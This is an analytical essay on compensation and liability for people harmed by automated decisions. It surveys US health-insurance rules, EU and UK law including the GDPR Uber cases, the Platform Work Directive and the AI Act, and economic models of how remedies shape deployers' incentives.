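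California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, prohibits software from refusing, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. A doctor or another qualified professional must make that decision and consider the patient's own records. State regulators can penalise insurers that break the law, but the Act gives patients no new claim for damages. Texas, Arizona, Maryland and Nebraska passed laws on automated denials in 2025. Such state laws have limited reach because federal law largely shields Medicare Advantage plans, and employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves, from state regulation.

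The federal government has also brought similar software into traditional Medicare. Its WISeR pilot, which started in six states in January 2026, uses technology companies to review requests for certain procedures the government considers prone to waste, such as knee arthroscopy for arthritis. A human clinician must make any decision to refuse payment. The companies receive a share of the money Medicare saves, adjusted for their performance, so they have a financial reason to recommend refusals. Patients can appeal through Medicare's ordinary process, but the pilot does not compensate them for harm caused by a wrongful refusal.

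## European rights to compensation for automated decisions

Several European statutes offer compensation that can apply to automated decisions, and data protection law covers distress as well as lost money. European law therefore looks more generous than the US rules for employer health plans, but none of these statutes makes a deployer pay simply because its decision was wrong. Claimants must show that someone broke a legal duty or supplied a defective product, and that this caused a loss the statute covers, as with claims against online platforms under the Digital Services Act.

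### App workers and the two-week deadline

*EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that about 43 million people in the EU work through apps, and that a worker can lose all their income overnight if an app deactivates their account. *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, sets rules for companies that use software to organise such work. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect and answer a request for review within two weeks.

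Under Article 11(3), if a decision infringes a worker's rights, the platform must correct it without delay and "within two weeks of the adoption of the decision". If it can't, it must offer "adequate compensation for the damage sustained".

The two weeks for correcting a decision therefore start when the platform makes it, not when the worker complains. Suppose a platform decides on 1 March to close a courier's account, and she asks for a review on 10 March. The platform has until 24 March to answer her. But if the decision infringed her rights, the platform should have corrected it by 15 March. A platform that waits for complaints will often miss the deadline for correction, which gives it a reason to check its own decisions.

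The directive is less clear about what the courier gets if the platform restores her account after ten days. At €90 a day she has lost €900, but Article 11(3) mentions compensation only where correction is impossible. She could argue that restoring the account does not fully correct the decision, because the platform cannot give back the missed shifts. A separate article requires states to provide redress, including adequate compensation, when a platform infringes rights created by the directive. National legislators could remove the doubt by stating that compensation covers lost earnings whether or not the account is restored.

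Article 11 also excludes "business users", a term from an earlier EU law for people who use a platform to sell goods or services to consumers as part of their own business. A self-employed driver could meet that definition. Eurofound's *Uber ruling* (2026) records that in January 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal refused to treat all Uber drivers in the Netherlands as employees. Drivers who run their own businesses might then have no right to a review or compensation under Article 11, although a human would still have to make any decision to close their accounts.

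The directive partly offsets this by presuming that someone is an employee if the facts indicate that the platform directs and controls their work. The platform then has to prove otherwise. For contracts that already existed on 2 December 2026, the presumption covers only the period from that date.

That was also the deadline for member states to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met it, according to a count by the news site EUobserver, reported in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026). About ten other states had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the directive. Germany had not published a draft law by late September (*Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive*, Eurofound, 2026). *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*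 (Stawiska, 2026) reports that some unions fear governments will use the directive to weaken existing labour laws.

In most of the EU, the courier can't yet rely on Article 11 against the platform, because a directive does not directly bind private companies. She might instead sue her government for failing to pass the law on time, which the EU's Court of Justice has allowed since 1991. Taxpayers would compensate her for the platform's decision. She would have to prove that a timely law would have prevented her loss, and few people would start such a case over €900.

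### The Uber and Ola drivers

Several drivers for Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company, used the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, rather than wait for the directive. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. A deployer can automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if legislation authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. It must then provide safeguards, which normally include the chance to reach a human and contest the result.

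The drivers sued in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters. In March 2021 the District Court ordered Ola to explain the logic of a fully automated decision, the first time a Dutch court had recognised such a right, according to van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021). A separate judgment that spring ordered Uber to reinstate six drivers and pay them compensation. Computer Weekly's *Uber ordered to reinstate six drivers fired by automated process* reports that Uber faced a penalty of €5,000 for each day it did not comply, up to €50,000. Uber did not defend the case, so this default judgment is weak evidence of what drivers could win in a contested one.

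The Amsterdam Court of Appeal gave three more thoroughly argued rulings in April 2023. One concerned the dismissals of four Uber drivers, three in Britain and one in Portugal. The other two, one of them against Ola, were about access to data (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Uber, Ola found to violate drivers rights including by unfair automated decisions*).

Uber had closed the four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. It said that software applying dozens of rules had flagged them and that two members of its risk team had then made the decisions. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that the court rejected this explanation for three of the drivers. Uber could not show how its staff had influenced the outcome, and there was no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers first. The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account.

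The court also rejected Uber's argument that its trade secrets justified withholding all information about the decisions. Uber had to disclose, in general terms, the factors its system had considered and their relative weight. Six months later, the District Court found that Uber had still not given two of the drivers a proper explanation. A statement by the drivers' union ADCU, *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, reports that Uber had described only the human review, which the Court of Appeal had already dismissed as symbolic.

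Uber's penalty for withholding the explanation was €4,000 a day with no upper limit, and after 146 days it had reached €584,000. Unlike a regulator's fine, it was payable to the drivers. If the two drivers shared it equally, each would receive €292,000, more than seven years' income for someone earning €40,000 a year. But the amount depended on how long Uber withheld the explanation, not on what the drivers had lost. If Uber had provided the explanation promptly, it would have owed no penalty, even if the drivers had been out of work for a year.

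To recover lost earnings, a driver would have to prove that the breach of Article 22, the absence of a human decision, caused the loss. If a careful employee would have found the same fraud and closed the account, the automation did not cause the loss. A driver who had not committed fraud has a much better claim, but may need Uber's records to prove it. An explanation of the decision is therefore useful to the driver, even though it has no monetary value itself.

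### A large fine and two claims for drivers

In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824.99 million for automatically closing and suspending drivers' accounts. The case began with a French complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French data protection regulator, CNIL. The Dutch authority found that software alone had suspended drivers suspected of fraud, and had suspended or permanently removed some with low customer ratings.

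Uber plans to appeal. It denies ever automating permanent removals and says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually short. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber also considers the fine disproportionate because it removed only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one kind of decision in one year, whereas the case covered 2018 to 2022 and included temporary suspensions. Still, if each of the 126 had lost €30,000, full compensation would have been about €3.8 million, less than half of 1 per cent of the fine. The drivers receive none of the fine, and a Swiss digital rights group is preparing a class action to seek compensation for them.

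A second collective claim goes well beyond dismissals. WIE International, a non-profit foundation, is suing Uber in the Netherlands on behalf of drivers in seven countries. Its summary of the claim, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, argues that Uber breaches Article 22 whenever its software sets a driver's pay or decides who gets a ride. Economists working for the foundation estimated that 48 per cent of the Dutch drivers in their data were earning less per hour than before, losing an average of €7,508 a year. In the UK data, two-thirds had lost an average of £5,337.

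These are preliminary estimates by one side, and even on these figures 52 per cent of the Dutch drivers earned the same or more. Uber may argue that pay fell because more drivers were competing for rides, or that its staff would have set similar prices by hand. The foundation has therefore added a claim for the profit it says Uber made from using drivers' data unlawfully, which does not depend on each driver's lost income. Dutch courts can base damages on a wrongdoer's profit, so this claim has better prospects in the Netherlands than in an English court applying Prudential.

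### Distress, proof and typical awards

Article 82 of the GDPR gives a right to compensation to anyone who suffers "material or non-material damage" because of a breach of the regulation. The controller, the body that decides why and how to use the data, normally pays. For an automated decision, the controller is usually the deployer. A vendor that only processes data on the deployer's behalf pays if it broke its own duties or ignored the deployer's instructions. If both are responsible for the same damage, the person can recover the full amount from either one, and the two then divide the cost between themselves.

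In a 2023 case about an algorithm, the Court of Justice explained what claimants must prove to get compensation. Austria's postal service had used statistics about people's addresses and backgrounds to estimate which political parties they might support. One man was offended at being linked to a particular party and asked for €1,000. The Court held that he had to prove a breach, some damage and a causal link between them, but that national courts could not reject his claim just because his distress was too minor.

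Later that year, the Court added that this compensation is meant to make up for the harm, not to punish. A reckless deployer therefore pays no more than one that made a small mistake, if the harm is the same. The claimant does not have to prove fault, because the law presumes it unless the controller shows that it was not responsible. In September 2025, the Court confirmed that worry and annoyance can count as damage if the person proves that they felt them and that the breach was the cause.

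Removing the minimum threshold did not make the awards large. These examples are mostly German, because German courts have decided many of the cases:

| Complaint | Court | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers copied a Facebook user's data in bulk | Federal Court of Justice, 2024 | Suggested about €100 for loss of control alone |
| The European Commission sent a man's internet address to the US | EU General Court, 2025 | €400, under a similar law for EU institutions |
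| A phone company unlawfully reported a disputed debt to a credit agency | Federal Court of Justice, 2025 | Upheld €500 |
| A credit agency scored people automatically | Regional courts in Bamberg and Bayreuth, 2025 | €1,000 and €3,000 |
| A company unlawfully reported a customer to a credit agency | Hamburg Higher Regional Court, 2024 | €4,000 |

The two awards for automated scoring are closest to this subject, but they come from lower courts, and other German courts have rejected similar claims. A person might reasonably expect between nothing and a few thousand euros for distress, which is rarely worth an individual lawsuit. A collective action would spread the cost, but if the court wants to know how each of 10,000 people felt, it must still assess thousands of individual losses.

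Financial losses can be larger. If a wrong credit score forces someone to borrow €20,000 at 11 per cent instead of 6 per cent, the extra interest is about €1,000 in the first year. Article 82 covers this in full, provided the borrower can show that a lender would have offered the cheaper loan.

The GDPR also covers some kinds of error better than others. If a deployer uses wrong facts about someone, it probably breaches the duty to keep personal data accurate. If it has no legal authority to use the data, it breaches the requirement of a lawful basis. Data protection law is harder to apply when the deployer applies a wrong rule to correct facts. The GDPR might still have covered a scheme like Robodebt, whose rule produced a false fortnightly income for each person, because that figure is arguably inaccurate personal data. The case would be weaker against a program that uses a person's correct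 income but applies last year's benefit rate.

### When the score comes from another company

Deployers often buy scores, which could leave a person with nobody to sue. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, estimates how likely people are to repay. After a lender refused a loan because of a poor score, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only a general outline and argued that the lender had made the decision. A lender in that position can answer that an employee decided, so Article 22 doesn't apply to the lender either.

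In December 2023, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The credit agency must then meet the conditions in Article 22 of the GDPR and can be liable if it doesn't. The same reasoning could apply to a vendor whose risk score a public body nearly always follows.

The ruling also partly resolves a criticism of the Amsterdam judgments. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, objected that the Court of Appeal had limited the right to an explanation to fully automated decisions, although an algorithm can be crucial even when a person makes the final choice. Austria's data protection authority had taken a broader view. After SCHUFA, a person can at least demand an explanation from the company that produced the score, if the decision depended heavily on it.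 The rule still does not cover an algorithm that merely influences a person who genuinely considers the case.

In February 2025 the Court of Justice clarified what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automatic credit check. The Court said she was entitled to learn the procedure and principles actually used on her data, in terms she could understand, and that a complicated formula wasn't enough. If a company claims trade secrecy, it must give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which weighs secrecy against the person's right to an explanation. This supports the Amsterdam court's refusal to accept secrecy as a complete answer.

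In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to make clear that a company can automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it. Supporters see this as a clarification that would help companies offer quick online services. The new wording would also make some claims harder, since an Uber driver could no longer argue that automating a decision was unnecessary because Uber's staff could have made it.

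### The United Kingdom's new rules

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since changed it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Most fully automated decisions with serious effects are now lawful if the deployer tells the person about the decision and lets them respond, get a human to intervene and contest the result. A decision counts as fully automated if no human had a meaningful part in it. Stricter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin.

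The right to compensation is almost unchanged, but fewer things now count as a breach. If Uber's software closed a London driver's account today, the lack of a human decision would not normally break UK law. The driver would have a claim if Uber gave him no way to contest the closure, or if it relied on inaccurate data about him. If he could have asked for a review but didn't, he may have no claim under these rules.

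The new approach has some merit. The old rule could make a company assign staff just to approve a good automated system's answers, which the Uber case suggests helps people little. Reviewing only disputed decisions is cheaper, but it relies on people to complain, and few do, even when most appeals succeed, as with Medicare Advantage refusals.

UK claimants also face obstacles in court. In August 2025 the Court of Appeal decided a case brought by police officers whose pension statements had gone to old addresses. It agreed with the EU's Court of Justice that harm need not reach a minimum level of seriousness, but said that a fear of misuse must be well founded. In 2021 the Supreme Court blocked a claim against Google on behalf of millions of iPhone users because the claimant did not try to prove what each person had suffered. That ruling concerned an older statute but still discourages mass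 claims for small sums.

### Why product liability leaves out a refused benefit

The EU's new Product Liability Directive replaces a 1985 law and covers products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems and programs used over the internet. Free and open-source software is exempt unless its developers supply it commercially. The manufacturer pays compensation, and for an automated decision the manufacturer is usually the vendor, not the deployer. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, an importer or another company in the supply chain may have to pay.

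The injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or a causal link that the injured person has shown to be likely.

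These rules would help considerably in a dispute about opaque software, but the directive covers only death, personal injury, damage to property and the loss or corruption of data. Personal injury includes medically recognised psychological harm. According to the directive's preamble, purely financial loss, privacy violations and discrimination do not create liability by themselves.

Suppose a faulty program wrongly stops a woman's benefit of €900 a month for five months. She is diagnosed with depression as a result, pays €2,000 for treatment and loses €3,000 in wages because she is too ill to work. She can't recover the €4,500 in benefits under the directive, but she might recover the €5,000 she lost through her illness. The directive defines a defect by the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a benefits calculator is not obviously a safety matter. The vendor could therefore still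 argue that its program was not defective, and courts have yet to decide whether that argument is correct.

The exclusion has a sensible origin. Product liability developed for things such as exploding bottles and faulty brakes, which can injure only a limited number of people in a limited number of ways. A mistake in lending software could cost 50,000 people different amounts of money, and the vendor might not be able to insure against it. Contract law and other statutes already deal with many such losses. But victims often have no contract with the vendor, and compensation matters most when an error affects thousands of people.

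### Complaints and explanations under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, mainly regulates how companies build and use AI. It gives individuals two rights but no claim for compensation. One is the right to complain to the national authority that supervises compliance, which is open to anyone with reason to think that someone has broken the Act. The authority can investigate and impose fines, but these go to public funds, and it can't order the company to pay the person who complained.

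Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The high-risk uses include deciding on public benefits, checking creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, and hiring or dismissing workers. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 covers decisions in which a human plays a real part. Metikoš complained in 2023 that the draft Act gave affected people no right to an explanation, and the final version partly met this objection.

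The EU's AI Act would not cover many of the systems that have caused the greatest harm, because its definition of AI excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS probably would not count as AI, while the Dutch risk model, which learned from past cases, probably would.

The rules on high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in May negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2027 for the uses listed above. The delay did not target the right to an explanation, which is in a different chapter. But that right depends on the postponed rules to determine which systems are high-risk, so its practical value is doubtful until December 2027.

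### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022, on the same day as the new product liability rules. It would have made two parts of an ordinary negligence claim easier to prove, but would not have created a new right to damages.

One change would have let a court order the provider or user of a high-risk AI system to disclose records about the system. If a defendant refused, the court would have presumed that the defendant had broken the relevant duty of care. The other change would have let the court presume that the defendant's fault caused the system's output, once the claimant had shown that the defendant was at fault and that this had probably influenced the output. The defendant could have tried to disprove either presumption.

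A bank might ignore its vendor's instructions and feed outdated income records into a lending model, which then rejects an applicant. At present, she may have to prove that the old records changed the model's output, which could require an expert and access to the system. The proposal would have let the court presume that they did. She would still have had to prove that the rejection caused her loss.

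She might have lost anyway, because the proposal left national law to decide which losses count. German negligence law generally does not compensate purely financial loss, while French law is more generous. The proposal was also not meant to cover cases where the AI system only advised a person who then made the decision, so it would have missed many automated decisions in which staff nearly always follow the software.

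In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement on it, and it formally withdrew it that October. Technology companies had argued that the new product liability rules, the GDPR and national law were enough. The member of Parliament responsible for a committee opinion on the proposal had called it premature because courts had little experience of the AI Act. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, argued that a directive would not have produced uniform rules because each state would have implemented it differently.

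Axel Voss, the German conservative who led Parliament's work on the proposal, called the withdrawal a strategic mistake that would mainly benefit large technology companies. Consumer groups warned that people would struggle to prove what had happened inside an opaque system. Others thought the proposal was too weak. In a 2025 study for Parliament's legal affairs committee, the law professor Andrea Bertolini recommended making operators of high-risk AI liable without proof of fault.

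The critics are right that product liability does not fill the gap, because it does not cover the financial loss from a refused loan. But the withdrawn proposal would have filled only a small part of the gap. A refused applicant first needs a rule that this loss can be compensated, and the Commission had left that to each country.

| Law | What the person must prove | Losses covered | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
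| Platform Work Directive, once in national law | The decision infringed their rights and caused damage | The damage, at least where the platform can't correct the decision | The platform |
| GDPR | A breach, damage and a causal link | Financial loss and proven distress, with no minimum | Usually the deployer, sometimes the vendor or score provider |
| UK data protection law since February 2026 | The same, but automating the decision is often no longer a breach | Financial loss and distress | Usually the deployer |
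| Product Liability Directive | A defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness | Injury, property and data, but not a refused benefit | The manufacturer, usually the vendor |
| AI Act | Not applicable, as it gives no right to compensation | None | Nobody pays the person; fines go to public funds |

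## How remedies change the incentive to decide correctly

Most of the laws described so far make the deployer pay for at least some of its mistakes. Whether this makes the deployer more careful depends on how often it has to pay, how much, and what it would cost to decide correctly. A remedy can be fair to the person who wins and have almost no effect on the deployer's behavior.

### The expected cost of one error

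Suppose a person who suffers a wrongful action has a chance *c* of challenging it, and that challenge has a chance *s* of succeeding. The deployer's expected cost for each wrongful action is then:

expected cost = *c* × (*s* × payment + handling cost)

The handling cost applies to every challenge, because the deployer has to deal with those it wins as well.

A hypothetical agency sends 10,000 debt letters a year, and 500 of them each demand £1,000 from someone who owes nothing. All 500 people pay, and each loses a further £600 in bank charges, interest and time. One in five challenges the debt, and three-quarters of those challenges succeed. Each challenge costs £100 to handle, whether or not it succeeds. A careful check of every letter would catch all the errors and cost £20 a letter, which is £400 for each error avoided.

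The £1,000 only moves from the person to the agency, so an error leaves the two of them together £600 worse off. Spending £400 to prevent it is worthwhile for society. For the agency, it depends on the remedy:

| Remedy | Payment | Expected cost per error | Agency's position after collecting £1,000 | Is checking cheaper? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund only | £1,000 | £170 | Gains £830 | No |
| Refund plus proven loss | £1,600 | £260 | Gains £740 | No |
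| Refund plus a fixed £600, paid automatically | £1,600 | £1,449 | Loses £449 | Yes, just |
| Damages scaled up for undetected errors | £10,667 | £1,620 | Loses £620 | Yes |

A refund alone would never give the agency a financial reason to carry out the check. Even if every victim challenged the debt and won, the agency would only have to return what it had taken and cover £100 in handling costs. ERISA's limit on what patients can recover weakens the incentive to check in the same way.

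Full compensation gives the agency only a slightly stronger incentive to check. If all 500 people challenged, a quarter of their valid challenges would fail, and the agency would lose £300 per error, which is still less than checking costs. If 90 per cent of those challenges succeeded, the agency would lose £540 per error and would do better to check. A more accurate appeal body therefore affects the deployer's incentives as well as the person's chances.

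The automatic payment works because it doesn't depend on anyone complaining. The table assumes that the agency can trace 90 per cent of the victims from its records and pay them at an administrative cost of £10 each. But each extra victim it traces costs it £1,610, so it has a strong reason not to look hard. If it traced fewer than about 87 per cent, skipping the checks would again be cheaper. An outside auditor would probably have to do the tracing, or at least test it.

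### Damages scaled up for undetected errors

The last row of the table uses a formula from Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*. It divides the victim's harm by the chance of being held liable, whereas Cooter and Porat's formula divides the injurer's gain by that chance. In the example the chance is 20 per cent × 75 per cent, or 15 per cent, so the damages are £1,600 ÷ 0.15, about £10,667. The agency pays more than the harm in the few cases it loses and nothing in the others, so its average payment equals the harm.

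Because the formula is based on the harm, it doesn't give the deployer a reason to make checks that cost more than the harm they prevent. If checking cost £50 a letter, which is £1,000 per error avoided, the agency would rather lose £620 per error than check, and society would be better off too.

Polinsky and Shavell would ordinarily allow punitive damages only where the injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability. Existing law, they note, instead emphasises how reprehensible and how rich the defendant was. Their reasoning may call for a large multiplier on damages for an honest programming mistake that few victims notice, and none for an outrageous mistake that every victim detects. They allow a possible exception for people who gain from malicious acts. The case for multiplying refunds to Robodebt's victims was weak once the Australian government had used its own records to pay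 them, though many of the other losses went uncompensated for years.

The formula is hard to apply because a court rarely knows how many errors went unchallenged. If it estimated the agency's chance of being held liable at 30 per cent when it was really 15, it would award £5,333, and the agency would still gain £180 from each error. Larger awards also attract more claims. If an award of £10,667 led 60 per cent of victims to claim, the agency would lose £3,860 per error, more than six times the net harm. The court would need to predict how many victims would claim at the award it set.

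Polinsky and Shavell point out that punitive damages against a company often punish its shareholders and customers instead of the employees responsible. Their deterrence argument still holds, since shareholders can press managers to change, but such damages are poorly suited to punishing the people at fault.

### Paying for errors in both directions

The example so far counts only the people who owed nothing. A deployer can also fail to act when it should, by leaving an illegal post online or not pursuing a genuine debt. If only wrongful actions cost it money, its cheapest policy is to act very rarely.

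Let *p* be the probability that an action is justified, *w* the deployer's expected cost when it acts wrongly, and *m* its cost when it wrongly fails to act. Acting costs (1 − *p*) × *w* on average, and not acting costs *p* × *m*. The deployer should therefore act when:

*p* > *w* ÷ (*w* + *m*)

A hypothetical platform receives reports about 800 posts. It estimates that 200 of them each have a 5 per cent chance of being illegal, 200 a 30 per cent chance, 200 a 70 per cent chance and 200 a 95 per cent chance. If those estimates are right on average, 400 of the posts are illegal.

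| Cost of removing a lawful post | Cost of leaving up an illegal post | Removes a post if the chance it is illegal exceeds | Lawful posts removed | Illegal posts left up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €1 | €9 | 10% | 210 | 10 |
| €9 | €9 | 50% | 70 | 70 |
| €81 | €9 | 90% | 10 | 210 |

Raising the price of a wrongful removal from €1 to €9 cuts the total number of mistakes from 220 to 140. Raising it again to €81 brings the total back to 220, but most of the mistakes are then illegal posts left up. The right threshold for removing a post depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If leaving up an illegal post does three times as much harm as a wrongful removal, the platform should remove anything with more than a 25 per cent chance of being illegal.

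Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while better checking reduces both. Better checking is worth more to the platform when both kinds are expensive. Suppose a careful reviewer could correctly decide all 400 posts in the two middle groups. In the first row, this would prevent 200 wrongful removals at €1 each, so the platform would pay at most €0.50 a post for the review. In the second row, it would prevent 120 mistakes at €9 each, which raises the maximum to €2.70 a post.

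Many platforms have been in a situation similar to the first row. *Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement* (Fiala and Husovec, 2022) describes a 2004 test in which a researcher posted an 1871 text by Multatuli, one of the best-known Dutch writers, on websites with ten internet providers. She then complained in the name of an invented rights holder. Seven providers removed or blocked the text, although it was labelled on the page as out of copyright.

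### A laboratory test of an outside dispute body

Fiala and Husovec recreated this imbalance in a laboratory at Tilburg University in 2018 and 2019 to test whether an outside dispute body could correct it. They paired 148 social science students, with one in each pair acting as the provider (the platform) and the other as the creator whose content it judged, though the instructions never mentioned platforms. The provider had 15 seconds to say whether a maze had a solution. "Yes" stood for taking the content down and "no" for keeping it up, and each answer was correct half the time. The creator could study the same maze for 30 seconds.

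The creator and the provider each started every round with 10 tokens. A takedown, even a wrong one, cost the creator 4 tokens and the provider nothing. But each time the provider wrongly kept something up, its risk of losing all its earnings from that set of five rounds rose by 10 percentage points.

The creator could pay 2 tokens to send the provider a complaint, called a counter-notice. Counter-notices took effect only 25 per cent of the time, to imitate how often real platforms ignore complaints. When one took effect, the provider could change its answer or lose a token.

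In half the sessions, the later rounds added a dispute body. If the counter-notice failed, the creator could pay the body 5 tokens to review the case. The body was programmed never to make a mistake. If the creator won, the provider had to reverse its decision and pay the creator 8 tokens. If the creator lost, the provider paid nothing.

| What happens after a takedown | Creator finishes with | Provider finishes with |
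|---|---|---|
| The creator accepts it | 6 | 10 |
| The creator sends a counter-notice that has no effect | 4 | 10 |
| The creator sends a counter-notice and the provider reverses | 8 | 10 |
| The counter-notice has no effect, but the creator wins at the dispute body | 11 | 2 |
| The counter-notice has no effect, and the creator loses at the dispute body | −1 | 10 |

Without the dispute body, creators did better to accept a takedown, which left them with 6 tokens. Complaining would leave them with an average of 5 (0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 4), even if the provider always gave way when a counter-notice took effect. With the dispute body, complaining brought a high return for a creator who was confident of being right and a low one for a creator who was wrong.

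The players learned these incentives. Among those who never had a dispute body, the providers' error rate rose from 28 per cent in the first 15 rounds to 42 per cent in the last 15, and wrongful takedowns grew from 59 to 72 per cent of the errors. Creators contested 20 per cent of takedowns at first and 12 per cent later. The last 15 rounds compare as follows:

| Result in the last 15 rounds | No dispute body | With a dispute body |
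|---|---|---|
| Wrongful takedowns, as a share of all first decisions | 30% | 19% |
| Content wrongly kept up, as a share of all first decisions | 12% | 18% |
| Takedowns that creators contested | 12% | 44% |
| Correct final outcomes | 58% | 75% |
| Provider's average earnings per round | 9.44 tokens | 8.22 tokens |
| Creator's average earnings per round | 7.24 tokens | 8.19 tokens |

Final accuracy rose by 17 percentage points, a statistically significant improvement. About 11 of those points came from the dispute body correcting decisions after creators complained. Creators used the body in 90 of the 97 cases where they could, and won 58 of them. At most 6 points came from the providers' own decisions, whose error rate fell from 42 to 36 per cent before the body ruled, a change that could have been chance.

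The providers mostly raised their threshold for takedowns, making fewer wrongful takedowns but apparently leaving up more content that should have been removed. Their first decisions became clearly more accurate only for easy mazes, where 74 per cent were correct with the dispute body and 61 per cent without it. For difficult mazes, the figures were 55 and 56 per cent. A penalty can make someone try harder, but that doesn't help much if they can't do the task in 15 seconds.

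Providers in the experiment could not hire reviewers or take longer over a case, as real platforms can, so the design left out the response that would matter most in the long run. It also favoured the dispute body by assuming that it was always right and always obeyed. A second analysis of the data gives a weaker result. The groups that later had a dispute body had already reached 70 per cent accuracy in their first 15 rounds without one, and their rise to 75 per cent was not statistically significant. Fiala and Husovec suggest that providers tend to get worse with experience, which would hide part of the benefit. The results in the other groups fit this explanation.

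The two researchers regard the EU's plan for out-of-court dispute bodies as a version of their proposal, but the fee rule now in force differs from the one they tested. In their experiment, a provider that had decided correctly paid nothing. Under the DSA, a platform usually pays the body's fee even when it wins, so having decided correctly saves it little once a dispute has begun. The platform can also reject the body's ruling. The experiment is decent evidence that people will use an affordable remedy that works, but weaker evidence that the DSA's remedy will make platforms more accurate.

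Fiala and Husovec warn that heavier penalties could make providers leave illegal content online to avoid disputes. They recommend setting the fees carefully, preferably after field experiments with different kinds of content.

### What flight-delay payments suggest

Airlines offer better field evidence on fixed payments. EU rules require them to pay each passenger up to €600 for a delay of three hours or more, without proof of loss. The rules cover every airline on flights leaving the EU, but only EU airlines on flights into it. For a long delay on a flight from New York to Paris, a French airline would have to pay but an American one would not. Both would have to pay on the return flight.

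Gnutzmann and Śpiewanowski (2023), in *Can consumer rights improve on-time performance?*, used this difference to estimate the effect of the rules. They found that covered flights were 5 per cent more likely to arrive on time and that the average delay was almost four minutes shorter. The effect was strongest for long-established airlines and on routes with little competition. Airlines presumably already have a reason to be punctual where passengers can easily switch.

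The airlines dispute that the rules work. Writing for the airline association IATA, Reynaert (2025) argues in *APRA Report Relies on Flawed Comparators and Ignores Long-Term Delay Trends* that European delays have risen despite the rules, mainly because of crowded airspace. He adds that airlines don't need the threat of compensation to avoid delays, since a grounded plane earns nothing. The rise in delays doesn't refute the 2023 study, because that study compared flights covered by the rules with flights that weren't, and crowded airspace would affect both.

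Reynaert objected mainly to a newer report by the same two economists, which an association of compensation-claims companies had commissioned. According to SkyRefund, itself a claims company, the report found that covered flights were up to 70 per cent less likely than flights in the United States to arrive more than three hours late. Weather and air traffic control differ between Europe and the United States, so Reynaert's objection to this report is stronger, and the earlier, smaller estimate is more trustworthy.

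He also says that the sharp three-hour limit makes airlines rescue flights that are about to pass it and neglect those already past it. Airlines for Europe, a lobby group, argues in *From three to five hours* that the limit should be raised to five hours so that airlines have time to send a replacement aircraft. It says this would help more than 6 million of the 13 million passengers delayed each year. Both sources have an obvious interest, but the problem is real. A benefits agency that owed £200 to anyone whose payments it wrongly stopped for 14 days would have a reason to settle cases on day 13 but little reason to hurry on day 15. A payment that grew every day would avoid this. The Dutch parents' compensation for distress works similarly, growing every half-year.

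The payments to passengers are fixed, but Śpiewanowski told Science in Poland that each passenger has to apply to the airline. He and Gnutzmann argue in *Consumer Rights Improve Service Quality* (2018) that enforcement makes the difference, and it comes partly from agencies that pursue claims. Such an agency can easily assess a claim for a known sum that needs no proof of loss, and one delay gives a planeload of passengers similar claims. If 150 passengers are each entitled to €600 and a third of them claim, the airline owes €30,000.

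This could carry over to a systemic error in debt notices or benefit cuts, where thousands of people have nearly identical claims, but less well to a single disputed decision. Everyone on a plane knows when it landed, but a person with a false debt may not know that it is false, and the deployer may plausibly deny it. Companies would also take a share of the money from people who can least afford to lose it. And airlines are mostly private companies that care about profit, while a tax authority may not.

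### Do payouts deter public bodies?

Daryl Levinson, an American law professor, argued in 2000 that governments respond to votes, not dollars. A factory that pays for its pollution loses profit, but when a government pays damages, the money comes from taxpayers, and officials suffer only if voters notice and care. Damages may therefore deter much less than economists expect, and could even have perverse effects.

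*In Defense of Making Government Pay* (Gilles, 2001) replied that damages for violating constitutional rights do deter officers and the cities that employ them. Gilles also thought damages were unlikely to make officials too cautious, because immunity already protects them unless their conduct was clearly unlawful. Lawsuits can also change behaviour by revealing information, even when little money is at stake. For example, the M5 driver's challenge to what was probably a £100 penalty exposed a national camera fault.

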